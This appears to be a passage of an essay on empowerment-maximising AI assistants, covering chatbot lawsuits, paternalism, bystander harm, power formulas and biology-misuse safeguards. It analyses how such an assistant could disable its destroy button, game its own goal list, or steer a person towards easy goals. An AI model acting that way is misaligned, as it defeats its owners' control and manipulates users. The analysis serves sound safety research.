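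The parents of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old, argue that ChatGPT was a defective product, less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes this theory as a familiar doctrine applied to a new situation. OpenAI denies the allegations and attributes any harm at least partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to the Hindustan Times in *From murders to suicides*. Eight state attorneys general filed further suits in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarises the main charge as that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about a harmful product. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it, according to the Associated Press in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging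 Face Hack* (2026).

Courts have so far established little about what caused the harm in these cases. The January settlements ended five cases without a verdict. In April 2026, a federal judge let the estate of a man who had killed his mother and himself continue its suit alongside a separate one in state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* shows that the judge was deciding whether both suits could run at once and did not rule on whether ChatGPT had caused the deaths.

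These cases are also only indirect evidence about empowerment, because the chatbots weren't built to maximise it. The plaintiffs mostly object that the chatbots agreed with people and encouraged them. An empowerment objective gives an assistant no reason to encourage suicide, which ends all of a person's other options. But it does give a short-sighted assistant a reason to provide information about suicide, and the plaintiffs also allege that chatbots did this.

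### How far a person's own choice should count

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against protecting people from themselves. He held that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, not for that person's own good. He argued that people usually know their own circumstances better than anyone who wants to interfere, and that they have a claim to live in their own way even when others could choose better for them.

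Mill allowed some exceptions. He excluded children, and he thought it right to seize someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn them, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. If there was only a risk of falling, and the person was an adult able to think clearly, he thought others should warn them and let them decide.

Mill made another exception, which is close to Cannell's view. He thought the law should not enforce a contract to sell oneself into slavery, because a person can't use the principle of freedom to give up freedom altogether. He saw that this reasoning could apply more widely, since ordinary life constantly requires people to accept restrictions on what they can do later. An empowerment maximiser applies it without limit, to a monastic vow as much as to slavery.

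The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed Mill's bridge example in *Harm to Self* (1986). He distinguished *hard paternalism*, which overrides a voluntary choice for the person's own good, from *soft paternalism*, which interferes only when a choice is not really voluntary or when others need time to find out whether it is. Feinberg accepted only soft paternalism. He thought the more dangerous and irreversible a choice is, the more voluntary it has to be before others should let the person go ahead.

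The studies of access to means support this kind of delay, because many people in a suicidal crisis would not make the same choice later. But soft paternalism is easy to abuse. If wanting to die counts as proof that a person isn't choosing freely, no choice to die can count as free, and soft paternalism becomes hard paternalism. Cannell comes close to this when generalizing from Bob, a man with a tumour, to everyone who wants to die.

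Oregon's assisted dying law is designed to avoid both errors. Two doctors must confirm that the patient is terminally ill and able to make the decision, and the patient must normally repeat the request after a delay. Roughly a third of the people approved since the law took effect have never taken the lethal medication. Some may have valued having the choice without wanting to use it.

Mill's principle limits the use of force, and an assistant that declines to supply a dangerous means isn't forcing anyone. His argument therefore counts heavily against an AI that would stop JenniferRM from ever leaving, but much less against a chatbot that withholds instructions and keeps talking. A chatbot usually can't examine the person, confirm their age or find out what they wanted a month ago. Under Feinberg's standard, that is reason enough to withhold the means, even though some of the people who ask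 will have chosen voluntarily.

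## Help that lets one person harm others

Mill's principle protects choices that mainly affect the person who makes them. But a user may want something that harms someone else, and an assistant can help them get it. Empowerment can reward such help because other people's bodies, property and choices are part of the world that a user's actions can change.

### Other people as part of the state

Suppose Nadia and Tom share a flat with four rooms, and futures differ only in where each of them spends the evening. Both can go to any room, so each has 2 bits of empowerment. Nadia's assistant then offers her an app that lets her choose Tom's room by controlling the locks. She can now bring about 4 × 4 = 16 futures, so her empowerment rises to 4 bits and Tom's falls to 0.

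An assistant that maximises Nadia's empowerment would give her the app even if she didn't want to use it. Effective empowerment doesn't count the app until she uses it, but then it rewards unpredictable use. Shutting Tom in a random room each evening would add 2 bits to her effective empowerment, while always shutting him in the same room would add none.

Much influence over other people is harmless. If Tom comes to dinner whenever Nadia invites him, her choice of whether to invite him determines where he spends the evening as reliably as a choice of whether to lock him in the dining room. Her empowerment score is the same in both cases, and only Tom's differs, because he can turn down an invitation.

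A designer could remove the reward for controlling Tom by describing futures only in terms of where Nadia is. But then nothing in the objective would concern Tom, and the assistant might push a wardrobe against his door to clear her path.

### Harm that nobody intends

Claire Yang and colleagues studied cases like the wardrobe in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. One of their examples is an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so the rest of the team struggles to find anywhere to meet. The manager never asked for that, and the assistant may treat the team's lost flexibility as part of the environment.

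They define *bystander disempowerment* as the effective empowerment a bystander loses because of the assistant:

$$D_B(\pi_A, \pi_A^{\text{ref}}) = J_B(\pi_A^{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A).$$

Here $J_B$ is the bystander's effective empowerment added up over time, with later moments counting less. $\pi_A$ is the trained assistant's behaviour, and $\pi_A^{\text{ref}}$ is the behaviour of a reference assistant working in the same place with the same people. If $J_B$ is 10 bits with the reference assistant and 7 bits with the trained one, $D_B$ is 3 bits. This comparison avoids blaming the assistant for walls that were already there.

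The paper also proves a theorem about when this happens. Suppose the trained assistant makes eight more trades than the reference assistant in which the user gains and the bystander loses, and each takes at least half a bit from the bystander. If everything else the assistant does gives the bystander at most 3 bits, the bystander ends up at least 1 bit worse off. The theorem shows little more than that losses can exceed gains, and experiments are needed to find out how often they do.

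Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts on a five-by-five grid, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. A simulated user and a simulated bystander walked to goal squares, which moved once reached. Boxes could block them both. The weakest assistant stood on the grid and could only push boxes. The strongest could move any box from a distance and freeze the bystander for three steps. In every layout, the researchers trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to help with the user's goal, then compared each with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

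| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the two objectives in the first two rows could easily be chance, but those in the last two could not.

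Apart from the 96%, these rates are less alarming than they look. They count any drop below the baseline, however small, so an assistant equally likely to help or harm the bystander would score about 50%. At a rate of 27%, the bystander did at least as well as with the random assistant in nearly three-quarters of the layouts. The random assistant is an odd baseline, though, because it sometimes freezes people when it can, which tends to make the other assistants look less harmful. The choice of layouts tends to raise the rates, since each layout started with the user hemmed in by boxes and kept the remaining boxes off the bystander's path, giving the bystander more to lose.

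The recordings of individual runs are more informative than the percentages. In one layout, an assistant could push boxes but not pull them. It pushed some toward the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal square for the rest of the run while the bystander kept trying to reach it. In another, the bystander started in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box at any time, but it left the bystander there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

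In these experiments, a person's score depended only on their own position three steps later. Unlike Nadia with her app, the user therefore gained nothing from controlling where the bystander went, and the harm came entirely from indifference.

### Why knowing the user's goal didn't protect the bystander

Goal inference was no safer overall than maximising empowerment in any of the four conditions, even though an assistant that knows where the user is going has no need to rearrange the rest of the grid. It did prevent one kind of harm, since the assistant helping with the user's goal did not block the bystander by staying on the bystander's goal, as the one maximising empowerment did.

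Wrong guesses about the user's goal can't explain this, because the "goal inference" assistant received the goal as part of its input, according to the paper's appendix. The experiment therefore shows little about inference, but it does show that knowing exactly what a user wants gives an assistant no reason to avoid harming others.

An assistant that maximises the user's empowerment can help bystanders by accident, because it scores higher when the user can reach more squares, and the space it clears is open to everyone. An assistant that serves a single goal only has to clear the way to that goal. Yang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the corner, where the bystander fared worse under goal inference.

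The researchers suggest that the goal-directed assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The assistant that used empowerment had less to gain from freezing the bystander because its calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random. This explanation is a hypothesis about one way of estimating empowerment, and a different estimate could leave the bystander unprotected.

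### Adding up everyone's empowerment

The obvious fix is to have the assistant maximise the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's. Yang and colleagues trained assistants to do this, with equal weights, on 110 new layouts in which people had to collect a key before entering their goal. An assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Bystanders also reached their goals more often, but users reached theirs significantly less often.

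A loss to the user isn't an objection in itself, since some of what the user lost may have come from disadvantaging the bystander. In practice, the assistant has to know what every bystander can do, which is hard in a street or an office.

The sum also has a flaw that couldn't show up in these grids. In the flat, Nadia and Tom have 2 bits each without the app, or 4 in total. With it, Nadia has 4 bits and Tom has 0, again 4 in total. So the sum is the same whether both are free or Nadia controls Tom. If the app also switched a new lamp on and off, the total would rise to 5 bits and the assistant would supply the app.

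Adding up people's options can mislead even when nobody controls anybody. Suppose Nadia and Tom can each reach eight places in town. Nadia's assistant can reroute a shared minibus so that she can reach sixteen. Their total rises by seven, but Tom can no longer reach one of his eight places, the clinic where he has dialysis.

| | Nadia | Tom | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old route | $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits | $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits | 6 bits |
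| New route | $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits | $\log_2 7 \approx 2.81$ bits | 6.81 bits |

Tom's loss may kill him, but it counts as 0.19 bits, so the assistant changes the route. Over a longer horizon, Tom would lose all his later bits if he died, which might reverse the decision. A longer horizon wouldn't help if his loss were grave but left his other options intact, such as losing the only route to his daughter's house.

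### Giving more weight to people with little power

Heitzig and Potham reject the plain sum. They require that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one should always count as an improvement, and that some losses to one person should be too large for another's gains to make up. Together with a few more technical conditions, this leads to the formula

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

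where $I_h$ is person $h$'s power in bits, based on the goals they can reach, and $\xi$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the formula protects those with least. For someone who can reach any of $k$ goals with certainty, $I_h$ is $\log_2 k$, so the examples carry over. Each person adds a penalty that shrinks as their power grows, and someone with no power at all adds a full 1.

Suppose Tom can reach two places and Nadia eight, and a new route would let Nadia reach thirty-two but leave Tom with one. The plain sum would rise from 4 bits to 5, but with $\xi = 1$, $P$ would fall from 0.68 to −0.04. The assistant therefore keeps the old route, and would do so however many places the new one opened to Nadia.

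Gains to several people could outweigh one person's loss. Heitzig and Potham prove that when everyone starts with 1 bit, gains to $k$ others can't outweigh taking away one person's last bit if $k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$. With $\xi = 1$, gains to one other person can't outweigh Tom's loss, but gains to two can if each goes from two options to five. Protecting him against gains to a million people takes a $\xi$ of about 20. But at that setting, if someone with 1 bit loses a tenth of it, no gain to a million people with 2 bits each can make up for the loss. Heitzig and Potham accept that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it as a form of minimal individual rights.

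The formula doesn't protect Tom's access to dialysis. When he and Nadia start with eight places each, the new route raises $P$ from 2 to 2.28 at $\xi = 1$, so it passes under the weighted measure too. It fails only if $\xi$ is above about 5.1, and it would then also fail if the place Tom lost were a shop he never visits. The weights depend on how many options people have, so they don't account for how much it harms Tom to lose dialysis in particular.

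Power over other people raises a further problem. Heitzig and Potham require every state of the world to belong to some goal a person might have, so a state in which Tom is injured counts as something Nadia might want, and being able to bring it about adds to her power. The formula will usually give Tom's loss more weight, but it still counts Nadia's ability to hurt him as a benefit. Heitzig and Potham say they haven't yet investigated people's ability to affect each other's power.

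### Users who mean harm

A longer horizon gave the assistant a reason to be cautious about self-harm, because a dead user has no empowerment. That reason disappears when the victim is someone else. In the earlier example, a user with four ordinary options per period and a discount of 0.95 has a total empowerment of 40 bits. Adding a fifth option that kills another person and works once raises the total, however likely the user is to use it. Even if they are certain to use it immediately, the total is 40.3 bits, unless the assistant expects the police to catch them.

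Adding the victims' empowerment to the sum restores some caution. Suppose the option would kill $k$ people, each with four options per period. The assistant then supplies it only if the chance of use per period is below the self-harm threshold divided by $k$. That is 0.85%, or about 1 in 118, for one victim, and about 1 in 118 million for a million victims. The threshold rightly falls as the possible harm grows. But to apply it, an assistant would have to know whether a stranger's chance of committing mass murder is one in 118 million or ten times that, and nobody can estimate that. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to be even less willing to supply means of harming others than means of self-harm, though this too is only a hypothesis.

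Dangerous help rarely looks different from ordinary help. People use skills such as finding software flaws or working in a laboratory for ordinary purposes far more often than for harmful ones, but an assistant that teaches these skills empowers both kinds of user.

Evidence from real attacks already exists for computer crime. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them included a politically motivated hacker, several profit-seeking criminals and a state spy. Each attacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such misuse is.

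### A trial with 153 novices

In biology, the worry is that AI could give amateurs abilities that only trained specialists used to have. According to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 had by early 2025 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. It was unknown whether an untrained person could turn such answers into laboratory work.

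*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either leading AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together model the production of a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain.

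Those two percentages are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

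Other features of the trial could have made the risk look smaller or larger. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But they had a fully equipped laboratory, which someone acting alone would have to find or build, and the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Work at a computer gave a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models working alone often did even better, so the novices weren't making full use of them. Together, the two studies suggest that in mid-2025 a lack of hands-on skill was a bigger obstacle than a lack of knowledge.

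Models have changed a good deal since that summer, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. According to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, Anthropic now says that its 2025 models were well below the level where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can't give the same assurance about current ones. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company says that its model Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to develop a biological weapon. The novice trial is therefore a useful baseline for 2025, but it shouldn't reassure anyone about 2026 models.

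### Fixed prohibitions

Developers address this danger by setting thresholds in advance and withholding help once a model may have crossed them. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain known weapons capable of catastrophic damage, and use them. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

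Anthropic isn't certain that its models have reached the lower threshold, but it treats them as if they had. Automated filters check requests and answers in real time, and only approved users can get exemptions. When testing Claude Mythos 5.1, the company concluded that the model hadn't reached the higher threshold, but it still restricted advanced biology research.

The restrictions now depend partly on who is asking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but it passes most biology research tasks to a less capable model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Organisations doing biomedical or security work can apply for Mythos.

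Banning such help is the opposite of maximising empowerment, because the developer deliberately withholds useful abilities from people who would almost all use them well. The loss is considerable. Anthropic acknowledges that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and that the model wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. Legitimate and dangerous work can look the same. Making a live vaccine, for instance, means growing the pathogen it protects against. For harm on this scale the loss seems worth accepting, because a ban doesn't require anyone to estimate a stranger's intentions to within a few parts in a billion.

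A threshold is useful only if the tests for it are reliable. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and found that Anthropic's conclusion about the higher threshold rested mostly on exercises in which people worked with the model and judged its help. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the newer model hasn't crossed that threshold either, but he doubts that this method would predict a sudden jump in ability.

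A ban also has to work in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on conversations with its own contractors. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University quoted by WDBO, is uncomfortable in principle with companies making such judgements for a whole society without democratic oversight.

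Prohibitions work best for harms that are rare, extreme and can be named in advance. They do little to prevent accidental harms, because nobody could list every box, meeting room or minibus route that matters to a bystander. A broader rule against reducing anyone else's options would stop an assistant from booking a table at a busy restaurant.

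## Measuring whether people can reach their goals instead

Most of the failures described so far come from an assistant's everyday objective, which prohibitions don't change. That objective rewards influence even when the influence gets nobody anything they want. The main proposed fix is to count the goals a person could attain.

### From single goals to a score

Heitzig and Potham treat a goal as a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which the person is in the garden. *Attainment* is the discounted probability that the person would reach that set if they pursued it:

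$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g,\\ 0 & \text{if the world has ended up elsewhere for good,}\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and the average covers both chance and what the person would do if they had goal $g$, according to the robot's model of them. The robot doesn't need to know whether they have that goal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a goal that the person is certain to reach in ten steps has an attainment of about 0.90.

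*Individual power* combines the attainments of all the goals in the *goal family*, the list of goals a person might have:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

The exponent $\zeta$ must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Suppose a person might want to be in any of four rooms. With $\zeta = 2$ and no discount, the scores are as follows.

| Situation | Attainment of the four goals | Sum of squares | Power |
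|---|---|---|---|
| Every room certain | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 bits |
| Two certain, two out of reach | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 bit |
| Some of each | 1, 0.9, 0.5, 0 | 2.06 | 1.04 bits |
| Whichever room they want, half the time | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Always the kitchen, whatever they want | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| A random room, whatever they want | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | −2 bits |

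When every attainment is 0 or 1, this is the log-count rule with goals in place of states.

Heitzig and Potham derive the power formula from axioms. Power must depend only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are. It must rise when any goal becomes more attainable, unreachable goals must add nothing, and a goal that is equally attainable in two situations must not affect which ranks higher. These requirements lead to a sum with one term per goal. A delay that reduces the attainability of every goal by the same factor must not change any ranking, and shifting attainability from a harder goal to an easier one must raise power. Each term is therefore a goal's attainability raised to an exponent above 1. The power a person has in two unrelated parts of life must also add up, which requires taking the logarithm of the sum.

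The axioms for attainment allow other formulas, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the discounted probability for its simplicity. They prefer $\zeta = 2$ partly for its symmetry. Since someone who can bring about any of four outcomes has 2 bits, someone whose outcome among those four depends entirely on chance should have −2.

The preference for reliability is the most questionable axiom. In the table, the person who gets whichever room they want half the time ties with the person who always ends up in the kitchen. If people are equally likely to want each room, the first succeeds 50% of the time and the second 25%. If the first person's chances fell to 49%, an assistant maximising power would always take them to the kitchen instead. Although Heitzig and Potham's formula favours the people with the least power, it favours whichever of a person's goals are already easiest to reach. An exponent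 of 1, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow, would rank situations by average attainment and remove this problem.

### Switches, crossed wires and long menus

In the switch board example, suppose the goals are to reach each of the four rooms. With the board free, the person can't reach any of them, so the sum is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. With the doors free, the person's power is 2 bits. Extra switches change neither score, because none of the goals involves them.

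Attainment also detects crossed wires. Two buttons that each open the right door 90% of the time give $\log_2(2 \times 0.81) \approx 0.70$ bits. If the buttons are swapped and the user trusts the labels, both attainments fall to zero. This test works only if the robot's model of the user is right. A robot that wrongly assumes the user knows about the swap will calculate an attainment of 0.9 for each goal and leave the wires as they are.

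The measure also accounts for people's mistakes. Suppose each of $k$ options leads to a different goal, and a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 3$ picks one. The chance that they pick the one they want is $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta} + k - 1)$, which falls as $k$ grows.

| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Power ($\zeta = 2$) | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits | 2.32 bits |
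| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |
| 1,000 | 2% | −1.36 bits | 9.97 bits |

Empowerment rises without limit as options are added, while power is highest at about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$ options, or 19 here. That is an improvement, but a person with 19 options still picks the wrong one nearly half the time. Raising $\zeta$ to 10 would reduce the menu that maximizes power to two options, and the person would then choose correctly 95% of the time. The length of that menu therefore depends heavily on $\zeta$, an exponent that Heitzig and Potham chose largely for its mathematical properties.

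Mistakes also give the robot a reason to ask for confirmation, as in the earlier example of a person who presses the wrong button 10% of the time. For a choice between two orders, suppose each press is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. If the robot acts only after $k$ matching presses (the order and $k-1$ confirmations) and starts again when they don't match, attainment is

$$C = \frac{\gamma^k(1-\varepsilon)^k}{1-\gamma^k\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^k-\varepsilon^k\big)}.$$

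The numerator is the discounted chance of getting every press right, and the denominator allows for starting again. At a 10% error rate, two presses (one confirmation) are best when $\gamma = 0.99$, and three are best when $\gamma = 0.999$, because later success is then discounted less. The robot doesn't always ask clumsier people for more confirmations, because a very error-prone person will also fail to confirm orders they meant to give.

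In 2025, Heitzig and Potham tested an earlier version of the measure in a small simulated grid. A locked door stood between a simulated person and their goal, and only the robot could fetch the key. In all five training runs, the robot learned to get the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without any information about the person's goal. This shows that a robot can learn to raise power in a simple world, but not that power is a better objective than empowerment, because the list of goals contained every open cell. An assistant that counted the cells the person could reach would also have had a reason to open the door.

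### Why the guarantees run one way

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove how attainment relates to the quantities that ignore it:

$$B(s) \;\le\; \mathrm{Rev}(s) \;\le\; I(\mathbf{A}\to\xi \mid s) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}(s).$$

The right inequality holds because empowerment is the maximum information a person's actions can carry. The middle inequality, where $\mathrm{Rev}$ is goal revelation, holds because a goal affects the world only through the person's actions, so outcomes can't contain more information about the goal than those actions carry.

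The quantity $B$ is a minimum that attainment guarantees. An observer could guess that the person wanted whichever goal they reached, and would be right at least as often as the average attainment. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts that success rate into a minimum number of bits learned. For $N$ equally likely goals, no two of which can both be met, and an average attainment $c$ of at least $1/N$, setting $\zeta = 1$ gives

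$$B = \log_2 N - h(1-c) - (1-c)\log_2(N-1),$$

where $h(x)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $x$. If a person can attain each of four goals 90% of the time, $B$ is 1.37 bits, so their empowerment is at least that high. If all four are certain, $B$ is the full 2 bits.

An assistant that makes every goal nearly certain must also give the person influence, but giving them influence may do nothing for their goals. The switch board gives 9 bits of empowerment with no attainment, and swapping the buttons leaves revelation at 0.9 bits while nobody gets what they want.

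Reading the chain backwards shows the most that people can achieve with a given amount of empowerment. Someone with 1 bit, however skilled, can average at most about 81% success across four such goals. Empowerment scores can therefore prove that people are doing badly, when the scores are low, but not that they are doing well.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a lower bound on how much information outcomes carry about users' goals, which a company could calculate from records of how people use its system. It compares how often users meet the goal they are pursuing with how often they would meet a goal chosen at random from the list. Suppose the list has ten goals, users succeed 80% of the time, and a typical session meets two goals, so the chance rate is 20%. The bound is then 1.2 bits. A positive bound does not show that users are succeeding, because it would still be 0.32 bits if users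 never met their own goal and every session met two others. Calculating it also requires a record of what each user was trying to do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the bound only for monitoring, since training a system to raise it would make it unreliable.

### When harmful outcomes count as goals

These guarantees apply only to the goals on the list. One of Heitzig and Potham's axioms, *coverage*, requires every state of the world to belong to at least one goal. They describe it as a weak form of neutrality about what people want. It also keeps the formula that combines people's power usable. Without it, a person might have no attainable goal and a power of minus infinity, and the total would then be minus infinity whatever the robot did for everyone else. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues can drop the axiom because they score one person at a time.

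Coverage requires that lying at the bottom of a lift shaft satisfy some goal. If the error-prone person from the menu example has four doors to places they might want to go, their power is 1.60 bits. Adding a door to the shaft lowers their power to 1.48 bits if no goal includes falling down it, because they might open that door by mistake. If falling down the shaft is a goal of its own, adding the door raises their power to 1.80 bits. An assistant using this measure therefore has a reason to remove the door in the first case and to install it in the second.

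A designer could meet the coverage requirement with a single goal so broad that every state satisfies it. The shaft would then add nothing to the score. But the designer would still have to choose which narrower goals to list, which means answering Sen's question about what people have reason to value.

The useless switches can cause the same problem here if goals are divided too finely, as they did with state descriptions. If every combination of location and switch pattern is a separate goal, power without a discount equals the earlier empowerment score for full final states. The board scores 6 bits and the doors 2.32, so the robot again leaves the person stuck in the hub. Covering every state doesn't cause this by itself, because a list with one goal for the hub and one for each room also covers every state, yet it gives the doors 2.32 bits and the board 0.

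Heitzig and Potham's alternative to a separate list is to make every state a goal, which builds that fine division into the measure. Where people can return to earlier states, for example by flipping a switch back, their version treats every possible path as a goal. Over three steps without a discount, the board then scores 9.19 bits and the doors score 4.81. In 2025, they had called single-state goals implausibly specific for complex worlds and noted that such a goal set behaves badly when someone refines the model of the world.

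### Changing the list instead of helping

Adding a goal to the list can never lower a person's power score, because an unreachable goal adds zero to the sum and a reachable one adds a positive amount. Whoever controls the list can therefore raise the score by adding reachable goals, without helping anyone.

Splitting one reachable goal into many has the same effect, as in the list that had eight entries for café drinks and one for seeing a doctor. An assistant that learns its own list of goals could favour such splits because they raise its score. Dividing the sum by the length of the list wouldn't solve this, since the assistant could then raise its score by dropping the hard goals.

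Heitzig and Potham warn that training might produce "convenient" but inaccurate goal sets and models of the world. They are particularly worried about the model of human behaviour. A robot that overestimates people's skill will also overestimate their power and see less need to help. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state that a robot maximising attainment can game the choice of its goal family. They have announced a companion paper on this failure and a design change to fix it, but the paper doesn't appear to be public yet. Settling the list of goals before the robot starts work would prevent tampering, but it would also preserve any mistakes in the list.

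Even when the list of goals is drawn up honestly, using it can work against the one goal a person actually has, because the sum also counts all the other goals on it. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. In their example, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot keeps the pause button working if it expects the person to press it less than about one time in eleven. Because destruction would end its help for good, the robot disables the destroy button unless it thinks the person is very unlikely to use it, so the button wouldn't work for an owner who has firmly decided to get rid of the robot.

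### Weighting goals by how likely they are

Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle course, though they haven't tested it. The robot would start out ignorant of the person's goals, update its beliefs as it watches them, and weight each goal by its probability $p(g)$:

$$I_p(s) = \log_2 \sum_g p(g)\,C_g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

If the robot learns quickly, it behaves like an assistant that relies on goal inference. If it starts with equal weights and never learns, it ranks situations the same way the unweighted measure does.

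The weights solve the problem of useless goals. Suppose the robot gives the four rooms 99% of the probability and divides the remaining 1% among the switch patterns. The weighted sum is at least 0.99 with the doors free and at most 0.01 with the board free. Adding switches divides the 1% among more patterns but doesn't increase it. Listing eight café drinks separately no longer gives the café extra weight either, because the eight goals share the probability that the person wants a drink there.

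The weights are predictions of what people will pursue, so they don't separate good goals from bad ones. Falling down a lift shaft rightly gets almost no weight, because almost nobody wants to. But when someone in a crisis starts to want something that would harm them, its probability rises, and the assistant has more reason to make it attainable. Sen's test is whether people have reason to value a goal, and the weights don't measure that.

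Weighting goals by how likely the person is to have them can also give an assistant an incentive to change those goals, which the unweighted measure does not. Suppose a person wants the garden with probability 0.8 and can reach it half the time, and otherwise wants the kitchen, which they can always reach. With $\zeta = 2$, the weighted sum is $0.8 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.4$. Persuading them to want only the kitchen would raise it to 1. An assistant therefore gains by steering the person towards easy goals if it values future situations by the goals it expects them to have by then.

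### The errors that inference brings back

To weight goals, an assistant has to interpret what people do. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which studies games in which a robot helps a person with a hidden goal, points out that each update to the robot's beliefs about the goal depends on its assumptions about how the person generally behaves. Suppose an assistant thinks a person is equally likely to be heading for the kitchen or the garden, and assumes that people turn left 90% of the time if they want the kitchen and 10% if they want the garden. After two left turns, it is almost 99% sure that the person wants the kitchen. If the person turned left only because that corridor is better lit, the turns were not evidence of either goal, and the assistant should still be 50% sure.

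The true goal may also be missing from the list. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, describe a person who pushes a robot arm to keep it further from her body. If the robot has no concept of distance from her, it attributes the push to some other goal and learns something she didn't intend. Keeping track of uncertainty about the listed goals doesn't help, because the robot still assumes that one of them is right. Bobu and colleagues propose that the robot learn less from a correction that fits the list poorly, which reduced unintended learning in a study with people and a real robot arm.

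Giving a robot a longer list of possible goals doesn't necessarily make it easier to notice that the person's actual goal is missing. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) explains that when a robot can choose among many goals, one of them will often fit the person's behaviour fairly well by accident. The robot may then treat the remaining mismatch as slight noise. The paper's method also can't distinguish a missing goal from a wrong model of how people act.

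Researchers have made progress on both problems. *AssistanceZero* tested an assistant in Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible structures, while earlier studies of this kind had fewer than 20 goals. In tests with a simulated builder, the assistant placed about 27% of the structure and cut the builder's own actions from about 200 to 158. It could also recover from errors. When it built walls too high and the person broke one extra block, it removed the rest. So goal inference can work even when the list of possible goals is huge. But the houses used for training and testing came from the same collection, and the method needs an accurate model of the person.

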